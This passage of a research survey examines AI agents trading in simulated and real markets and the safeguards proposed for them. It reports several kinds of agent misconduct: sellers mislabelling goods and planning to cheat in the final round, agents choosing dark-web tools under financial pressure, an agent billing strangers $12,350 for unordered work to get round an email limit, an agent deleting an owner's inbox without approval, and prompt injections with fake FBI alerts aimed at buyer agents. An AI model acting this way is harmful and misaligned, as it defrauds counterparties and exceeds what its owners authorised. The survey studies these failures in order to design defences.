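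Because the markets ran in parallel, Anthropic could compare how the same person fared with different agents. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic also ran a regression on all 782 deals in the four markets, which estimated the effect of each side's model while holding the item constant. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each effect is about a fifth of the typical price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

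If the two models had bargained equally well, chance would have produced a gap this large about 3% of the time for sellers and 1.5% for buyers. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents chose their own deals, so Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining harder. One of the company's comparisons probably overstates the effect. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of changing the buyer's model, so much of it may come from differences in what the two groups traded.

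Tougher instructions did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from their higher initial asking prices. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others. In Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), agents from six offices traded books. The company re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

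Some bad trades happened because agents knew too little about their owners. One agent in Project Deal bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, because nobody had told it about the first. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because of agents' limited knowledge of their owners. These are single-agent failures rather than bargaining failures, since the agent would have bought the second snowboard from a person too.

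### A worse bargain that nobody noticed

Participants in Project Deal rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced. Deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06 and deals made by Opus 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

The survey is weaker evidence than the prices. With only 28 people, the result would be statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred the same model. If 61% of all users preferred what Opus got them, as in the survey, a sample of this size would give a significant result only about one time in six. Some participants may well have noticed a difference. On the other hand, they saw the results of all four markets side by side, which no customer of a real agent would.

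Whether the worse bargain counts as a failure depends on the standard. An agent that sold above its owner's minimum price had followed its instructions. The money a Haiku seller lost was a transfer to the buyer. The owner may still have been better off than without an agent. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), a chapter on the economics of AI agents, treats the choice to use one as a trade-off between decision quality and effort saved. An owner may reasonably accept $2.50 less on a sale to avoid an evening of haggling.

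That defence works only if owners know what they give up for the convenience. The people represented by Haiku had not chosen it and did not know it was their agent. It failed them in the sense that another available agent would have done better. If customers in general cannot tell a good agent from a poor one, the market for agents also fails, because a company gains little by offering a better one.

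Under the replacement test, most of the loss came from the Haiku agent itself. In one market, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. In another, a Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. The difference in asking prices accounts for $20 of the $30 gap, and it would have remained if the buyers had been scripts that paid whatever the sellers asked. Human hagglers could have caused the other $10.

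The participants in Project Deal were all colleagues, every agent was a version of Claude, and nobody had much reason to cheat, so it was not an open market.

### Early offers in Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a larger market with 100 invented customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or contractors, each represented by its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one. The purchase was worth twice the average price of the items to the customer if it met every requirement and nothing if it missed any, but the customer paid either way.

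When the search returned the three best-matching businesses, agents on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With an ordinary text search, all the models did worse, and the drop was larger for the smaller open-weight models. One of these, Qwen3-14b, did badly with both kinds of search. It sometimes stopped before paying or bought things without any apparent criteria.

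Longer lists of search results made the choices worse. When the researchers raised the number of results from three to 100, total customer benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The scoring magnifies these falls. At average prices, a correct purchase gains the customer the price of the meal and a wrong one loses the same amount, so each switch from right to wrong lowers the total by twice that price. If every customer still bought something at the average price, a 65.4% fall would mean that at most a third of purchases had switched from right to wrong.

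Bansal and colleagues suspect the cause was a strong preference for early offers, which they found in every model. They estimate that a fast reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good offer. If the first of three offers were ten times as likely to win as each of the others, it would win ten times out of twelve, whatever its price. With a longer list, an agent is more likely to contact unsuitable businesses, and one of them may answer first.

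This bias is a single-agent failure, because scripts that sent the same offers in the same order would have benefited equally. It could lead to an interaction failure if sellers' agents learned of it and began competing on speed instead of price. The experiment tested customers' choices and did not let such a race develop.

The researchers also had businesses use their descriptions to try to manipulate customers' agents. Some invented awards or reviews, and some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, ordering agents to choose their restaurant or faking an emergency alert that the FBI was investigating their competitors. Bansal and colleagues report that models across the study were vulnerable to manipulation. Here too, the attacker wrote the text in advance, so a fixed script could have posted it. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier,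 and current agents may resist more of these tactics.

### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

Undercutting depends much more on how agents respond to one another. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five firms, each a language-model agent, selling the same product for 365 days. Each unit cost a firm $1, and staying open cost $2 a day. About 30 customers, all simple programs, came each day, looked at a limited number of firms and bought from the cheapest.

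Suppose all five firms charge $1.50 and serve six customers each. Each earns 6 × $0.50 − $2 = $1 a day. If customers see every price, a firm that cuts its price to $1.45 takes all 30 of them and earns $11.50, while the others sell nothing and must cut their prices too. Once the price drops below $1.33, five firms sharing the customers equally all lose money, even though each sale still brings in more than the product cost.

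When customers compared three firms, 13 of the 15 firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt over three runs, as did 10 of the 15 run by GPT-5.4, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Karten and colleagues write that many firms had priced the product below $1, losing money on each sale. This makes sense only as a gamble on outlasting every competitor. After the price war, the surviving Gemini and GPT firms ended up charging customers more than three times the product's cost.

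This failure came from the agents' interaction, since four rivals with fixed prices would not have kept lowering them. The model also mattered, because the same market remained stable with Sonnet agents. Other failures depended on how many firms each customer could see. When each customer saw only one, a lower price attracted nobody, and bankruptcies were rarer. Most firms failed when customers saw all five, whichever model ran them, even after the researchers told every firm to keep its price above cost.

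Telling only some firms to hold their prices did not always help. When customers compared three firms, GPT-5.4's bankruptcy rate was 67% with no firm given this instruction and above 80% with three of the five given it. The difference could be chance, since the sample was small, or the firms that held their prices may have lost their customers to the other two.

The simulation also gave firms little time to recover, because its profit formula deducts 5% of a firm's cash as tax each day. A firm that starts with $500, sells nothing and pays $2 in daily costs runs out of money in about 51 days. Without the tax, it would last 250 days. A real business with savings could wait much longer for its rivals to give up.

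### One seller behind many names

The second simulation in Agent Bazaar resembles the Sybil campaigns found in real agent registries. Twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers, and one dishonest agent controlled three, six or nine of the sellers. It advertised poor cars as good ones, using a different writing style for each seller identity. When an identity's share of positive reviews fell below 30%, the agent replaced it with a new one that had a starting score of 80%.

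Buyers avoided most of the fraud. The dishonest agent took less than 5% of the revenue when it used three false sellers. When it used nine, it controlled three-quarters of the sellers but took only 10–17% of the revenue, depending on the buyers' model. Honest sellers also lost business, because buyers made fewer bids as the number of suspicious listings grew.

The fraud was easier to spot than it would be in an open market. Only real buyers could leave reviews, and they judged sellers by the car they had received. The false sellers' scores sank to 40–50% and usually stayed there, since the agent did not replace a name until its score reached 30%. A fraudster free to choose when to replace a name would do so much sooner. The ratings that protected the simulated buyers would also have been easy to forge on the ERC-8004 registries.

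The researchers had also assigned the agent its dishonest role, so the results show how buyers cope with a fraudster but are no evidence that an agent would choose to commit fraud.

### Sellers that planned to cheat at the end

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high- or low-quality goods and could advertise them as either. The platform set the price according to the advertised quality, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

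| Delivered | Advertised | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | High quality | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality | Low quality | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality | High quality | $6 | −$4 |
| High quality | Low quality | −$1 | $9 |

Before the sellers acted, the researchers questioned them about five ways of exploiting a rating system. Every seller in every run showed an intention to cheat near the end, when bad reviews could no longer hurt. Sellers showed an intention to start again under a new name in 63.4% of cases, and to exploit the first rounds, before any ratings existed, in 43.4%. Lei and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern among human sellers on eBay, whose negative feedback rose 44% before they left the site.

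The agents' actions were much milder than their plans. On average, 45.8 of 357 sales per run (13%) were low-quality goods sold as high-quality. From the second round on, the ten sellers produced a total of about 10–13 low-quality goods per round, and labelled some of them honestly. If all ten had cheated as much as their budgets allowed, they would have sold 90 low-quality goods in the last round. Each seller may have kept its plan by mislabelling one item, but there was nothing close to mass fraud.

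Asking a model what it intends to do helps identify strategies it can recognise and may consider, but the answers are a poor guide to how often it will use them. A question about cheating in the last round can give the model the idea, and the model doesn't have to act on its answer. A score of 100% in all five runs may also mean that the question made it too easy to say yes.

Lei and colleagues say that the agents exploited these weaknesses without explicit instruction, which is narrowly true, but the prompt made profit the sellers' only objective and let them advertise any quality they liked. Cheating also carried no penalty, because buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, whatever the seller's rating. GPT-4o was surprisingly honest compared with a pure profit-seeker, which would have cheated on every item from the first round.

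The researchers then let sellers guarantee their claims with an $8 deposit, which a deceived buyer could collect by paying $1 for a check. Cheating on a guaranteed item earns $6 − $8*p*, where *p* is the chance the buyer asks for a check, so honesty earns more once *p* exceeds one in four. False sales fell to 14 out of about 462 per run. The deposit alone cannot explain this, since a seller could cheat without offering a guarantee and still sell everything. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a rational seller would have done so. The option of a guarantee seems to have changed what the agents considered doing, perhaps because the rules now drew attention to honest advertising.

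In another test, the researchers told sellers about rising fees, a price war or heavy debts. Without guarantees, false sales averaged between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, compared with 45.8 in the original market. Sellers in this test could also message one another, unlike those in the original market, so the pressure may not have caused the drop.

### What failing firms do next

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper based on 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions, is mainly about financial pressure. In the first of its three experimental phases, agents run businesses in a supply chain, and ordinary coordination failures between them can make a business lose money. The second phase examines which tools the agents use to recover the money. In the third, agents with a browser reach a simulated checkout designed to hide that the purchase is illegal.

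Many of the firms went bankrupt. Hollbeck and colleagues found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often it uses them, and that these choices were often harmful, such as turning to the dark web. They repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models. Two of these were "abliterated", meaning that their tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. The results for those two indicate what a criminal could do with a modified model and should not be averaged with the rest.

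The phases involve different kinds of failure. A bankruptcy caused by poor coordination between firms is an interaction failure, but the harmful choice that follows is a single-agent failure, because the agent would face the same pressure if a fixed script had drained its money. The full sequence can also be rare even when one phase is common. If half the firms went bankrupt, a fifth of those chose an illegal tool and half of these completed the purchase, only 5% of firms would complete the sequence.

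A test with real money suggests that agents don't need to be near bankruptcy to behave badly. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. One, running on Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's software. When its email providers limited its messages, it began sending invoices through the payment company Stripe instead, billing strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. A Grok 4.5 agent sent similar invoices for $81. Nobody paid, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

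The seven agents still had most of their money, having together spent about $360 of their $2,100, not counting $2,800 in model fees that the company paid. Qwen's agent was trying to get round a limit on email, and in its written reasoning it described the invoices as a legitimate way to follow up on free audits. An ambitious goal and a blocked route were enough to produce this behavior without any other agent being involved. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 15 businesses run by newer models for Andon Labs all lost money too. The best-performing model, GPT-6.2 Astra, lost an average of $89 out of $1,000 per business, so its businesses were not close to bankruptcy either.

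### How the simulations compare with open markets

Because their market was simulated, Karten and colleagues could replace Gemini with Sonnet, change nothing else, and see the bankruptcies disappear. The rush into FEET, by contrast, happened only once and with one model.

However, researchers also choose the rules, and different rules can reverse the result. Agent Bazaar's firms charged too little, but Karten and colleagues note that competing agents in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, formed price cartels and charged too much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports both collusion and coordination failures in experiments on groups of Claude agents. A simulation cannot establish whether agents will more often charge too little or too much in a market with different costs, customers and models.

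No one has documented an open-market price war like the one in which sellers' agents drove one another out of business. There is also no documented case of an agent that built a good reputation and then cheated its last customers. This may only mean that few agents have sold to strangers for long enough, or earned enough money to be worth competing for.

False identities are the closest match between the simulated and real markets, but they were used differently in each. Agent Bazaar's fraudster used many names to sell bad cars to genuine customers. In the real markets, false identities were used to write ratings or, in Revenue Cell's case, to buy from their own seller. Agent Bazaar ruled out both methods by letting only genuine customers buy and review. Anyone in an open market can introduce new tricks that a simulation's rules don't allow.

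Simulations are better at identifying what attackers will try than at predicting how much money they will take. Magentic Marketplace's fake awards resemble the forged board documents that fooled both agents in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom shop, and the simulation's prompt injections resemble posts on Moltbook. The newsroom shop lost money, but nobody has traced a loss to a Moltbook post.

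The lack of recorded cases is not evidence that unnoticed bad bargains are rare. An owner who sells the ruby for $35 without knowing it could have sold for $65 has nothing to report, and a ledger would show only an ordinary payment. Anthropic found the price difference in Project Deal because it sold the same ruby again with another agent.

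## Which safeguards the record supports

Developers and researchers have proposed remedies for most of the recorded failures but have tested few remedies with real money. The simplest remedy, a limit that ordinary software enforces regardless of the model's output, is also the best supported. The case for repairing ratings rests mainly on calculation, and there are almost no rules on who pays for an agent's mistake.

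### Limits that the model cannot override

In DX Terminal Pro, the contest in which agents crowded into FEET, agents could trade the money in their owners' vaults but not withdraw it. Barton and colleagues report that the vault's program also stopped agents from changing the owner's settings or calling other programs on the blockchain. Owners could cap the size of each trade and its slippage, the gap between the expected price and the price obtained. Before an order was submitted, separate software checked that the token was on an approved list, that the vault held enough money for the trade and that the order respected the owner's limits.

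The ban on withdrawals would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from accidentally sending tokens to a stranger after misreading its balance, because its wallet would have had no function for sending them. It would also have blocked the AIXBT theft if the dashboard gave the intruder only the agent's powers, but not if it also gave the intruder the owner's.

This argument rests on how the vault works, because DXRG did not run a comparison group without the limits. The company reports that 99.9% of valid orders settled successfully, but that figure leaves out every order that failed the checks. If the checks rejected 200 of 1,000 orders and 799 of the remaining 800 settled, the rate would still be 99.9%. The median vault still lost about half its stake through swaps that the limits permitted.

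This safety makes the agent less useful. A vault agent could not have bought a forecast or paid a supplier. If an agent has to pay strangers, its owner must rely on a spending cap, and the right level is hard to choose. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, notes that loose limits allow large unauthorised payments and tight ones block legitimate purchases. *SoK* says ERC-8004 provides spending limits, but the standard's registries don't set any, so an operator has to add them separately.

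A cap of $500 per transfer would have allowed the $300 gift that Lobstar Wilde intended to send and blocked the larger one it sent, provided the software could look up the token's price. The cap would not have stopped ten transfers of $500, so a wallet also needs a daily limit. The newsroom shop had an $80 limit on purchases without approval and still ended more than $1,000 in debt.

### Instructions to the model

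Instructions in a prompt take almost no effort to add, and they change behavior. DXRG revised its prompt 24 times in roughly three weeks before the contest. After it removed rule-like wording and told agents that past decisions were not precedents, the share of test sales justified by invented rules fell from 57% to 3%, although the error continued in the live contest.

Small prompt edits also had unintended effects. When DXRG moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first, the share of agents' written reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. Another version of the prompt suggested how often agents should wait at each activity setting. Agents treated the suggestions as targets, and those on the most active setting traded less often (8.3% of their turns) than those on the middle setting (10.7%).

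An agent may keep following an instruction after it has been deleted. In DXAP, DXRG's later system for trading with borrowed money, Barton and colleagues found an agent that opened 31 of its 32 positions under a deleted strategy and still cited that strategy three weeks later.

In DXAP, DXRG tried to make agents more careful by having them calculate how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated their position. Agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of those positions and 1.2% of the others, but this comparison alone doesn't show that stating the distance made liquidation more likely.

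This doesn't prove that stating the distance does harm, because DXRG did not choose at random which trades came with a statement. Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state the distance when they were already making an aggressive trade, and their other figures show that this could explain nearly the whole gap. Trend-following agents on the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the 6,400 positions, and roughly 18% of those ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of the rest.

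Suppose these aggressive agents always stated the distance, while whether the other agents stated it was unrelated to risk. Then 5.5% of positions with a stated distance would have ended in liquidation, compared with 1.4% of those without, even if stating it had no effect. The evidence against the instruction is that agents chose positions of the same size whether or not they stated the distance, so it did not achieve its purpose.

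Automatic exits look more promising. Barton and colleagues compared each position's actual result with what it would have been under a fixed rule that closed it after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, with about 60% of the improvement coming from the 205 positions that had ended in liquidation. The fleet would still have lost money. Most of the accounts were simulated, so exits in a real market might have got worse prices.

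An automatic exit protects a position only if the software sets it. In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new positions had no exit because of a quota on exit orders. DXRG proposes opening the position and setting the exit in a single order, so that neither can succeed without the other. Automatic exits would still close some positions too early. In the most volatile assets, a typical hourly price move was nearly as large as the 2% stop, so the stop would sometimes sell just before a recovery.

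DXRG also tested software that reads an order and flags it if liquidation seems likely. When it flagged a tenth of all positions, it caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, but about eight of every nine flagged positions were false alarms.

### Herding within the limits

None of these controls would have prevented the rush into FEET. Each of the 1,544 agents could buy within its owner's limits, and the problem was that so many bought at once. Mao and colleagues conclude that checks on individual agents cannot prevent herding. They propose automatic pauses in trading and a requirement that large fleets use several models.

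Using several models may not help much, because Ross and colleagues found that different models' trades were correlated too. DXRG could have imposed a pause because it ran every agent, but a pause would also have prevented owners from selling. An open market may have no one who can stop trading, since traders can set up another pool for the same token. Limits on individual agents, such as a cap on forwarding, are more useful against chain messages.

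### Repairs to the rating registries

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* makes six recommendations for ERC-8004, none of which the researchers built or tested. The most important is that every rating should refer to a completed payment or task. Between 98.7% and 100% of the ratings on the three blockchains referred to neither, so the rule would have kept out nearly all the fabricated ratings.

It would also have kept out most honest ratings, and customers of free services might never be able to leave one. The researchers suggest starting with a milder version, in which the registry accepts every rating but counts those with evidence separately. The other five recommendations also have gaps and drawbacks.

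| Recommendation | Recorded problem it addresses | What it would miss or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide agents without a working link to a valid registration file | Ratings of 11,800 agents on Base that had no link to a file | Fraudsters can copy a valid file, as many owners did on BNB Smart Chain |
| Give each type of score a fixed unit and range | Revenue figures entered as scores | A false score of 100 is still valid, and new kinds of measurement have to wait for a definition |
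| Use a median and limit each reviewer's influence | One reviewer who rated the same agent 1,181 times | A fraudster can use more wallets |
| Make influence more expensive, through a deposit or payment volume | False ratings that cost less than six cents each | Customers with little money have less say |
| Limit the combined influence of reviewers with a shared source of funds | The linked wallets behind most ratings on Base and BNB Smart Chain | Honest customers of one exchange may have to share a vote |

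Using the median would limit the effect of extreme scores, but less so when an agent has few ratings. An agent with two ratings of 80 needs two false ratings of 100 to reach a median of 90, as many as it needs to reach an average of 90.

### A hundred paid purchases for $3

One weakness of proof of payment is that the buyer and the seller can be the same person. Suppose an operator buys its own $1 service 100 times through a platform that charges a 3% fee. It pays $100 and gets $97 back, so 100 verified purchases cost it $3 plus any network fees. Each sale returns 97 cents towards the next purchase, so before network fees the operator needs only $3.97 to start and has 97 cents left at the end.

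Making *n* purchases at price *p* with a fee rate *f* costs the operator *npf*. Giving more weight to larger payments therefore raises the cost only by the fee on the extra spending, so $10,000 of apparent sales would cost $300 at a 3% fee. Raising the platform's fee to 30% would make the original 100 purchases cost $30, but honest sellers would lose 30% of every real sale.

Requiring proof of payment for each rating would end free mass rating and make each false rating more expensive, but it can't establish that a purchase was genuine. Revenue Cell, the seller that apparently bought from itself on Agoragentic, would have met this requirement because its purchases were all paid for. On Base, linked wallets wrote most of the ratings that came with a proof of payment.

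### A cap on what can reach a fraudster

AgentValve, a proposed payment system, doesn't try to identify false reviewers. It limits how much money honest buyers can have at risk with them. The *AgentValve* study describes a network in which every link from one agent to another has a capacity, the amount of money for which the first agent trusts the second. A payment works as follows:

1. The buyer's software looks for one or more chains of links to the seller with enough unused capacity to cover the payment.
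2. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, pays the seller and reserves the capacity that the payment uses on each link.
3. If the buyer reports good service, the program releases the reserved capacity and adds the amount paid to a direct link from the buyer to the seller. A neutral report only releases the capacity, and a bad report destroys it.
4. If the buyer has not reported by a deadline, the program treats the silence as a neutral report.

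If honest agents' links to a fraudster's accounts have a total capacity of $20, honest agents have at most $20 at risk at any one time. The fraudster can create 10,000 more accounts that trust one another without limit, but a payment from an honest buyer still has to cross those links. Revenue Cell's purchases from itself would have gained it nothing, because they would have added capacity only between its own accounts.

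The study proves this limit and tests it with up to 10,000 false identities. The amount at risk stayed at the limit, but it grew in proportion to the number of identities under two simple rules that trusted sellers according to their good reviews. Neither rule had any defence against false identities, so the test shows that the software works as designed, but not that it outperforms other defences.

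The design depends on a set of starting accounts, called TrustRoots, that are assumed to be honest. Whoever chooses them has influence over a market that is supposed to have no central operator. A new seller can get its first link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity, so a seller that pays $10 and then cheats a buyer out of $10 gains nothing.

That calculation assumes the buyer notices and reports the fraud. If the deadline passes first, the capacity becomes available again and the seller can cheat someone else. The cap therefore limits the loss at any one moment but not the total over time. Dishonest buyers can also leave bad reports on honest sellers, which destroys capacity that others need. With chains of up to ten links, each dollar that attackers pay to honest agents can destroy at most $9 of capacity between honest agents. Attackers can also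 tie up capacity by buying repeatedly and never reporting, a problem the study leaves for future work.

The main drawback for honest buyers is that the system refuses some of their payments. The researchers built a sparse network of 1,055 accounts from real Ethereum transfers and tried 100 payments. Only 13% went through when each could use a single chain of up to two links. With up to eight chains of ten links, 50% went through, and 44% would have failed under any setting because the network lacked capacity. On an artificial network with many more links, every payment went through under the most permissive settings. The system may therefore suit a mature market better than today's small ones.

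Processing a common payment on Ethereum would cost $0.04 to $0.21, several times the median x402 payment of one cent, although other blockchains charge less. The system also would not prevent poor bargains like those in Anthropic's Project Deal, because a chain of trust does not establish whether a price is good.

### When abandoning a good name pays

A seller can also build a good reputation honestly and then exploit it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when this is profitable.

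In the model, an agent attracts more business when it has a better score and a longer record. It handles *v* in money each period. An honest agent keeps a fraction *f* of it as a fee, while a dishonest one takes a larger fraction, *θ*, once and then starts again under a new name. Each period's income is worth *β* times as much as the previous period's, where *β* is below one. If reputation changes very slowly, staying honest is worth a total of *fv* / (1 − *β*), before the cost of providing the service.

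Suppose an agent handles $1,000 per period, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. With a discount factor *β* of 0.9, staying honest is worth $60 / 0.1 = $600, while stealing brings in $700. If the agent's reputation grows until it handles $10,000, the figures become $6,000 and $7,000, so the advantage of cheating rises from $100 to $1,000 and the better reputation makes the agent less trustworthy. If *β* is 0.95, staying honest is worth $1,200 at the original volume, more than the $700 from stealing, so a better reputation strengthens the reason to stay honest. The effect changes direction at *θ* = *f* / (1 − *β*), where *θ* is the share the agent could steal and *f* is the fee rate.

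These calculations leave out what the agent could earn under its new name and what that name would cost. A $200 charge for a new name would keep the smaller agent honest but not the larger one. Honest newcomers would also have to pay it, and most would be kept out, since the average agent on Base with traceable payments had received only $16.74 and most had received far less.

A deposit set in proportion to the money an agent handles rises with the amount it could steal. If the agent must lock up 20% of that money and loses the deposit when caught cheating, stealing brings in $500. If locking up money costs 3% per period, the agent's fee income from honest work falls by a tenth, from $60 to $54. That income is worth $540 in total, which is more than the agent would get by stealing. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger deposits lead honest agents to put less effort into quality, because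 extra business is less profitable.

The theoretical work on deposits uses numerical examples and no market data, so nobody knows how large a deposit a real market would need. Revenue Cell lost a $5 bond when Agoragentic banned it, and that amount was evidently too small to deter it. Optional deposits seemed to reduce false sales in the simulation by Lei and colleagues.

Someone also has to decide whether a seller has cheated. ERC-8183, a proposed standard for jobs between agents, holds the buyer's money until an evaluator approves the work. Mao and colleagues warn that compromising the evaluator gives an attacker a new way to cheat. A seller's deposit also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, such as Claudius selling metal cubes at a loss.

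### Records of what the owner allowed

After an unwanted purchase, an owner needs evidence of what the agent had permission to do. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has a record of the order, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction.

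The purchase can go through because the shop sees only a valid access token, which the customer may have approved weeks earlier for purchases in general. The shop doesn't see the instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, partly closes this gap. According to Luitel, it creates records of the limits the user approved and of the information each party saw. But AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records or who bears the loss. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues also wrote that AP2 had no widely adopted implementation.

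Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into a rule, which the customer approves and the provider signs. The shop would check the rule before accepting an order, and a reference number for the task would link the records of all the companies involved. Because the check can prevent a loss, it matters more than the records, which only help explain one.

If Summer Yue's email service had made a similar check of the rule before each deletion, it could have stopped her agent, which began clearing out her inbox after its software dropped her instruction to wait for approval. The check would probably not have prevented the AIXBT theft, because an intruder in control of the operator's dashboard could have approved a new rule. Honest users would have to approve a rule for every task. The reference number would also let companies link a customer's activities, so Luitel recommends that it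 expire quickly.

### Who bears the loss now

The wallet's owner bears the loss from a blockchain payment unless the recipient or a platform chooses to return the money. The owners in DX Terminal Pro bore their agents' trading losses and had joined knowing that their money was at risk. Luitel's shopper can challenge the charge, but would struggle to prove that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

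The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would improve the evidence without settling who pays. According to Luitel, it would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but it would not expressly require records that connect one company's part of a transaction to another's. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had authorised an agent. In a February 2026 draft outlining its own work on agents' identities, NIST starts with agents inside organisations and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later, although open markets consist largely of such outside agents.

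Mao and colleagues suggest a division of duties under money-laundering rules. Whoever deploys an agent would prove their legal identity, the company that runs the platform would watch for suspicious payments, and the law would treat the agent as an automated process with no duties. Victims would then have a known person to pursue, though the proposal would not decide who compensates them. It might have deterred the people behind the false ratings, but it would not have helped in the Lobstar Wilde case, where the owner was already known. Honest operators would have to give up their anonymity, and agents could no longer enter a market with only a new key pair.
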